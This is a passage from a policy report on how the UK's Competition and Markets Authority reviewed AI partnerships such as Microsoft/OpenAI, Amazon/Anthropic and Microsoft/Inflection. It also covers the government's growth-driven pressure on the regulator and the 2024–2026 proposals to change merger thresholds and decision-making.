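None of these figures isolates the effect of the CMA's AI reviews on investment, and doing so would be hard. A researcher could compare funding for AI startups in the UK and similar countries before and after December 2023, but demand for AI was growing quickly everywhere, and American and European authorities were examining some of the same partnerships. The developers in the five cases were also all American (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection) or French (Mistral), so any effect on British startups would have been indirect, through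 their investors' expectations about future deals.

OpenAI's fundraising is some evidence against a strong deterrent effect. Its $6.6 billion round in October 2024 came ten months into the CMA's inquiry, and Microsoft, the investor under investigation, took part. OpenAI also obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from a group of banks. But OpenAI was one of the most sought-after companies in the world, and a small startup with one interested buyer is in a much weaker position.

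CCIA explained the lack of examples by saying that deals abandoned early leave no evidence. This is true, so the effect could be larger than the record suggests. But it doesn't show that the effect exists, and investors who dropped deals because of the CMA could say so, at least anonymously.

The dispute over numbers reflects a deeper disagreement about which mistakes do more harm. CCIA argued that wrongly obstructing a partnership is worse than wrongly allowing one. In its view, if AI stays competitive, new developers will undercut any company that buys a rival and then raises its prices. If the market instead naturally tips towards one or two companies, merger control could not have prevented it, and the CMA could use its newer powers over digital markets. Weil similarly argues that the arrival of models such as China's DeepSeek makes a "winner takes all" outcome very unlikely.

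This argument leaves out a third possibility, which worried the CMA. The market could become competitive or concentrated, depending partly on who gains influence over the leading developers. In its optimism about new entrants, CCIA also assumes that they can get enough computing power, which a handful of cloud companies supply. If those companies can absorb each promising rival early, investors may become less willing to back developers that want to stay independent. Merger control could therefore encourage some investment as well as discourage it, and the evidence does not show which effect is larger.

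### How the government took up the complaint

The government acted without waiting for better evidence. In January 2025 it removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because, according to the BBC, it was unhappy with his response when it asked regulators for ideas to stimulate economic growth. The Chancellor said he was removed because he did not share "the strategic direction that this government are taking", according to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, replaced him as interim chair.

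In February the government told the CMA to prioritise "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions". This was part of a strategic steer, a statement of what ministers want from the CMA, which the government finalised in May 2025. Weil notes that the steer also covered the UK's appeal to international investors.

The CMA had meanwhile begun its own programme, the "4Ps", named after its aims of improving pace, predictability, proportionality and process. In February 2025 it proposed to clarify how it claims jurisdiction, so that businesses could better predict which deals it might investigate. It also began to review how it handles global deals. Late in 2025 it finalised a new approach to remedies, the changes that companies offer to get a deal approved. Akin's *Q2 2026* (2026) counts around 75 reforms completed or under way by April 2026. The government promised in March 2025 to consult on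 changing the legal tests themselves.

The AI reviews were only one reason for these reforms, which Akin traces partly to criticism of the CMA's initial decision to block Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision. That decision put the CMA at odds with other major regulators. Some of the changes are sensible whether or not reviews deter investment, because companies benefit from earlier certainty and clearer guidance has little downside for the public. The case for intervening less often, however, depends on the deterrent effect being real and fairly large.

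### Whether the pressure threatens the CMA's independence

A regulator may hesitate to challenge a large investor if the government can remove its chair for having the wrong priorities. Foxglove made this charge about the OpenAI decision. When the BBC asked the CMA for a response, it referred the BBC to Bamford's post.

A&O Shearman, a law firm that advises large companies, has a similar concern about the government's January 2026 proposal to have committees of the CMA's board make the final decisions in Phase 2. Independent panels currently make those decisions, and the CMA's leaders have no say in them. The firm argues that this separation stops legitimate government influence over the CMA's strategy from turning into interference in particular cases. The panels could not have protected the five AI inquiries from such interference, since none reached Phase 2, but they would matter in any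 AI case that did.

The government says it will safeguard the CMA's independence in merger decisions. It also finds it odd that the people who answer to Parliament for the CMA's performance are barred from some of its most important work. The CMA supports the change and says the Competition Appeal Tribunal will continue to provide "close legal oversight".

Akin doubts that the tribunal is much of a safeguard. The tribunal recently upheld the CMA's decision to unwind the betting company Spreadex's purchase of Sporting Index, and Akin describes its review as a "narrow backstop" that companies cannot rely on to challenge the substance of a decision. The tribunal also acts only when someone brings a case. If political pressure made the CMA too lenient, the merging companies would have no reason to challenge its decision, so a competitor or campaign group would have to.

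The CMA still intervenes in mergers. In January 2026 it ordered the services company Aramark, which had already bought Entier, to sell Entier's UK business. It also reviewed the merger between the picture agencies Getty Images and Shutterstock. It dropped its concerns about stock images worldwide a few days after the US Department of Justice cleared the deal, but as of April it still had provisional concerns about editorial images in the UK. Akin concludes that the CMA is still willing to act on problems that mainly affect the UK. Neither case involved a large technology company investing in an AI developer, the kind of deal where the growth agenda and merger control are most likely to conflict.

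Gurr had become the permanent chair by April 2026. By September, the CMA's home page described its "clear end goal" as economic growth and household prosperity. Sarah Cardell, the chief executive during the AI inquiries, was still presenting the CMA's work in November (Cardell, 2026, *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study*).

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and promised to rebuild British industry through public procurement and to put essential services under stronger public control, according to Xinhua's *Andy Burnham takes office as British PM, unveils new cabinet* (2026). It is hard to tell from those pledges what his government wants from merger control. Koopman (2026) reported in *'Pro-business' Burnham eyes Reynolds return to top business job*, two days before Burnham took office, that he planned to bring back Jonathan Reynolds as business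 secretary, the post Reynolds held when the government removed Bokkerink.

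## Proposals to change the merger thresholds

Parliament changed the size tests before the CMA closed its last AI case. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 raised the turnover threshold, exempted small deals and added a new test for large companies. The CMA applies the new figures to deals completed on or after 1 January 2025, and none of the five AI decisions depended on them. In January 2026 the government proposed further changes, intended to make it easier for businesses to tell which deals the CMA can review.

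### What the 2024 Act changed

*Part 3 Mergers*, as amended, raises the turnover threshold from £70 million to £100 million, so more young AI developers fall below it. The share of supply test keeps its 25% threshold but now also requires at least one of the businesses to have UK turnover above £10 million. This exempts mergers between small firms, but not those involving a large technology company, whose own turnover satisfies the condition.

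The new "hybrid" test widens the CMA's powers. A deal meets it if:

- one of the businesses supplies or acquires at least 33% of some category of goods or services in the UK;
- that business has UK turnover above £350 million;
- the other business has a link to the UK, which can be as slight as supplying customers there.

The deal does not have to increase the 33% share. According to Travers Smith's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, this is the first UK test of its kind, and it is meant to catch killer acquisitions and mergers between companies that do not compete directly. That suits AI partnerships, because a cloud company is often more a supplier to an AI developer than a competitor. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the CMA's mergers intelligence staff are checking deals against the new test.

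The CMA notes in its current merger guidance that special merger thresholds applied to targets in certain fields, including AI, until the National Security and Investment Act 2021 removed them. The hybrid test partly fills that gap, though it depends on the buyer's size rather than on what the target does.

The 2024 Act also requires companies to report some deals in advance, but only if the CMA has designated them as having strategic market status, as set out in *Part 1 Digital Markets*. Such a company must report a deal that would take its holding of shares or votes in a business with UK activities or customers to 15%, or past 25% or 50%, if it has paid at least £25 million in total for its stake. It must also report some joint ventures. Once the CMA has accepted the report, the company must wait five working days before going ahead.

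This duty does not cover acqui-hires. A company that hires a team and licenses its technology acquires no shares or votes and forms no joint venture, so Microsoft would not have had to report the Inflection deal even if the CMA had designated Microsoft. The duty would not cover a cloud contract either, but it would cover a purchase of non-voting shares, because it applies to shares as well as votes.

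The business secretary could extend the reporting duty to team hires by regulation, without a new Act, after consulting the CMA and with Parliament's approval. This would not give the CMA more power to review such deals, but the CMA would learn of them early. Early notice could matter because the CMA learned of Google's rights over Anthropic about eighteen months after the companies first agreed to them.

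### The closed lists and the new decision-makers

The Department for Business and Trade's *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026) opened a consultation that ran from 20 January to the end of March. The department thought the share of supply and material influence tests were "too open" and proposed a closed list for each.

The CMA can currently measure a share of supply by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers "or some other criterion, of whatever nature". The department would delete that last option from both the share of supply test and the hybrid test. The CMA would still choose the category of goods or services.

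For material influence and de facto control, the CMA could consider only:

- shares or voting rights, for example of at least 15%, or a holding of any size combined with other factors;
- seats on the board or the right to appoint directors;
- special votes or vetoes over strategic decisions;
- access to confidential strategic information;
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements.

Ministers could amend either list later if new problems arose.

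Most of the second list comes from the CMA's guidance, but the guidance also leaves room for other factors in exceptional cases, which a closed list would not. For instance, it is unclear where Microsoft's November 2023 offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff would fit.

Access to confidential information, on the other hand, would be a new entry. Macfarlanes' *Refining The UK Competition Regime* (2026) points out that many passive investors want strategic information without seeking any influence over the board. The CMA's guidance currently lists access to certain information among the ordinary protections for a minority investor, which are unlikely to confer influence. The proposal, which is meant to reassure investors, could therefore make a routine contract term look suspicious.

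The consultation also set out how committees of the CMA's board would decide Phase 2 cases in place of the independent panels. At least half the members of each committee would be non-executive directors or outside experts, but senior CMA staff could sit on or chair the committees. Staff who had decided a case in Phase 1 would not decide it in Phase 2.

### Why almost nobody expected more certainty

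The CMA published its response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* (CMA, 2026), on 10 March. It supported both closed lists, wanted nothing added to them and strongly supported the new committees. It thought the lists would give businesses more certainty, but also said they were in line with its current practice. If that is right, the lists will prevent little of what the CMA does now.

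Several law firms came to that conclusion. Slaughter and May's *Response to DBT consultation on refining the UK competition regime* raised no concerns about the lists but said they only codified current practice. Ashurst said the lists would not make the rules more predictable. Davis Polk thought the CMA could still capture most deals, and noted that the department had done nothing about the vague "UK nexus" in the hybrid test.

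UK Private Capital's *Refining our competition regime* (2026) explains most clearly why the share of supply list would change so little. The association represents about 600 firms, including private equity and venture capital investors. It argued that most of the uncertainty comes from the CMA's freedom to choose the category and the geographical area before it measures anything. In the Inflection case, for example, the CMA had to decide to look at chatbots before it could count visits to their websites.

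UK Private Capital, the investors' association, expected the reform to have "limited impact in practice", so even if the current tests put investors off, these lists are unlikely to bring many of them back. It wanted the government to replace the share of supply test with one based on market share, and to consider replacing material influence with the stricter standard of "decisive influence" that other countries use. It also asked for safe harbours covering ordinary investor protections.

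Cleary Gottlieb's *Response to Consultation by Department for Business & Trade* (2026) proposed a simpler rule that nobody could have material influence without at least 25% of a company's shares or votes. The law firm said the CMA had reduced business confidence by stretching its tests in global technology deals. It also wanted to remove two measures from the share of supply list: "price", which it thought was unclear, and the number of workers, because it thought counting them might discourage companies from employing people in the UK.

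Cleary Gottlieb's rule would provide the certainty that the department's list does not, but, like CCIA's bright line, it would miss influence from contracts for computing power. If a cloud company supplied nearly all of a developer's computing but held 24% of its shares, the CMA could not intervene.

The consumer organisation Which? (2026) wanted the CMA to keep its full discretion over how it measures shares, because newer business models can be hard to fit into fixed categories. It would accept a list of factors for material influence only if the list included an open-ended factor. It argued that the government had not shown that more predictability would be worth the risk of missing a harmful merger.

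Which? thought too little enforcement was now the main danger to consumers, and pointed out that the CMA had prohibited no mergers in 2025. This is limited evidence of weak enforcement, since companies may have offered changes that resolved the CMA's concerns or proposed fewer harmful deals. Which? had a stronger case when it complained about the consultation's lack of evidence. Freshfields, a law firm that advises businesses, made the same complaint, saying the consultation contained "no meaningful analysis of the status quo position" and hardly considered alternatives.

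UK Private Capital surprisingly made one of the best arguments for Which?'s position. It observed that many digital services are free to use and make money indirectly, so value, price and number of workers are poor measures of their importance. Usage and the amount of user data may be better measures, but neither is on the list.

Respondents split differently on Phase 2 decisions. Cleary Gottlieb and UK Private Capital broadly accepted the committees, provided that companies gained a full right of appeal and access to the CMA's evidence. The Competition Appeal Tribunal can currently quash an unlawful or irrational decision but cannot substitute its own view of the merits. Cleary Gottlieb also wanted outside experts to make up more than half of each sub-committee. Which? opposed the change because it feared political interference and doubted that busy board members could study each case in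 depth.

### Three AI deals under the new tests

The effect of these changes is easier to see if one imagines companies making the same AI deals today.

The hybrid test would be most likely to change the outcome for Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. The CMA dropped that case because the deal was too small under the old tests. Anthropic's low UK turnover would not matter under the hybrid test, since it has UK customers and Amazon's UK turnover is far above £350 million. The deal would still qualify only if Amazon supplies at least 33% of some category of goods or services in the UK.

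Cloud computing is the obvious category in which to measure Amazon's share. CCIA had accepted that Amazon might have more than 25% of public cloud services, but the hybrid test requires 33%. The CMA could also choose a narrower cloud service, or a category with no connection to AI, such as one of Amazon's retail businesses, and it would very probably find one in which Amazon meets the threshold.

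The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, a question it avoided in 2024. The proposed lists would not make this easier. The cloud contract would remain relevant as a commercial arrangement, and the CMA could still measure Amazon's share by value.

The 2025 decision on Microsoft and OpenAI would be the same, because neither the Act nor the proposed lists would treat an increase in influence that stays within material influence as a new merger.

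The hybrid test might, however, have made a difference to Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019, because it requires only a UK link, not UK sales. OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK, so whether it had such a link would depend on what else it was doing there. A similar investment today in a developer with even a few UK users would probably qualify, and the CMA could review it before the time limit ran out. The CMA would still have to consider a review worthwhile, which it did not in 2019.

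The CMA could still review the Inflection deal under the 2024 Act, and it would no longer need to count ChatGPT as Microsoft's. Microsoft could probably reach a 33% share on its own in a category such as office software. It might still argue that the team it hired had no UK link, because the chatbot and its users had stayed with Inflection, but the CMA rejected much the same argument in 2024.

The closed list might also matter most in Microsoft/Inflection, because the CMA measured share of supply by website visits. The CMA could argue that visits are a "quantity" of the service supplied. If a court disagreed, the CMA would have to use something like revenue, and Inflection had so little UK revenue that it might not have added to Microsoft's share. The CMA would then have to rely mainly on the hybrid test for jurisdiction.

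| Deal | Original result | Under the 2024 Act | With the proposed lists | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon/Anthropic | Too small to review | Probably large enough, but influence undecided | No further change | Amazon's share of the chosen category; its actual influence |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | No new level of control | No change | No change | For the 2019 investment, OpenAI's UK activities at the time |
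| Microsoft/Inflection | Reviewed and cleared | Reviewable without counting ChatGPT | Probably still reviewable | Whether website visits count as "quantity" |

Macfarlanes concluded that the CMA "would still have had grounds" for its inquiries into AI partnerships under the proposals. That seems right, because commercial arrangements are on the list and were central to all four partnerships. The department also proposed no change to the low standard of proof in Phase 1. Even Microsoft's stake of less than 1% in Mistral would not have ruled out an inquiry, because the list allows the CMA to consider a holding of any size together with other factors.

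Cleary Gottlieb's 25% rule would have had a much larger effect. It would have ended the Mistral case immediately and probably the OpenAI case too, since Microsoft had no voting rights in OpenAI. It might also have weakened the CMA's original case on Inflection, which relied on counting ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's.

The lists would not make inquiries faster either, and the department did not propose a legal limit on pre-notification, which took up nearly all of the OpenAI inquiry. The CMA has set itself a non-binding target of 40 working days for this stage, compared with a previous average of 65.

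### Proposals for more scrutiny

The proposals in the consultation would leave the four-month limit essentially as it is and would not add any mention of team hires to the statute. The CMA can still rely on its Inflection decision, which its guidance now cites. Microsoft had little reason to challenge that decision in court, because the CMA cleared the deal.

A moderately longer time limit would not have solved the OpenAI problem. About three and a half years passed between Microsoft's first investment and the briefing note it sent the CMA in February 2023, and few businesses would accept a limit that long. It would make more sense to let the CMA review a large increase in influence even when the investor stays at the same legal level. But this would reopen deals that investors now regard as settled, so the law would need to define a large increase fairly precisely.

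Some calls for tougher scrutiny concern how the CMA uses its existing powers. *CMA* (Lawson, 2026), a blog post about a competition event in London, quotes a report by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank. The institute asked the government for a new strategic steer stating that "proactive, rapid and bold enforcement is pro-growth". It wanted the CMA to prioritise lower barriers for new competitors over investment from established companies. The government committed to very little in its reply, saying it backed the CMA to use its tools "as robustly as it considers necessary".

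A new steer would not need legislation and could lead the CMA to investigate more partnerships, but it could not have given the CMA jurisdiction over OpenAI.

### The Competition Reform Bill

The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech on 13 May 2026, before publishing a response to the consultation. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*, the official summary confirmed that the government generally intended to go ahead with the reforms, including replacing the panel with a new decision-making model. *Compete Overhaul*, from the entrepreneurs' policy newsletter tenpolicyupdates, noted that the bill would give the CMA's board "a role" in merger decisions, but did not think this confirmed that the panel would go.

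The newsletter also said that the criteria for share of supply and material influence were still too broad, and that the government should address this when it introduced the bill. It reported that the change of prime minister had put the legislative programme on hold, and that the new government might change the bill or its approach to competition.

At the end of October, the web page for the Department for Business and Trade's consultation, *Refining our competition regime*, still carried the notice "We are analysing your feedback" and a label identifying it as the previous government's work. Unless Parliament passes a new law, the CMA will continue to judge AI deals under the 2024 Act's thresholds and its own guidance.
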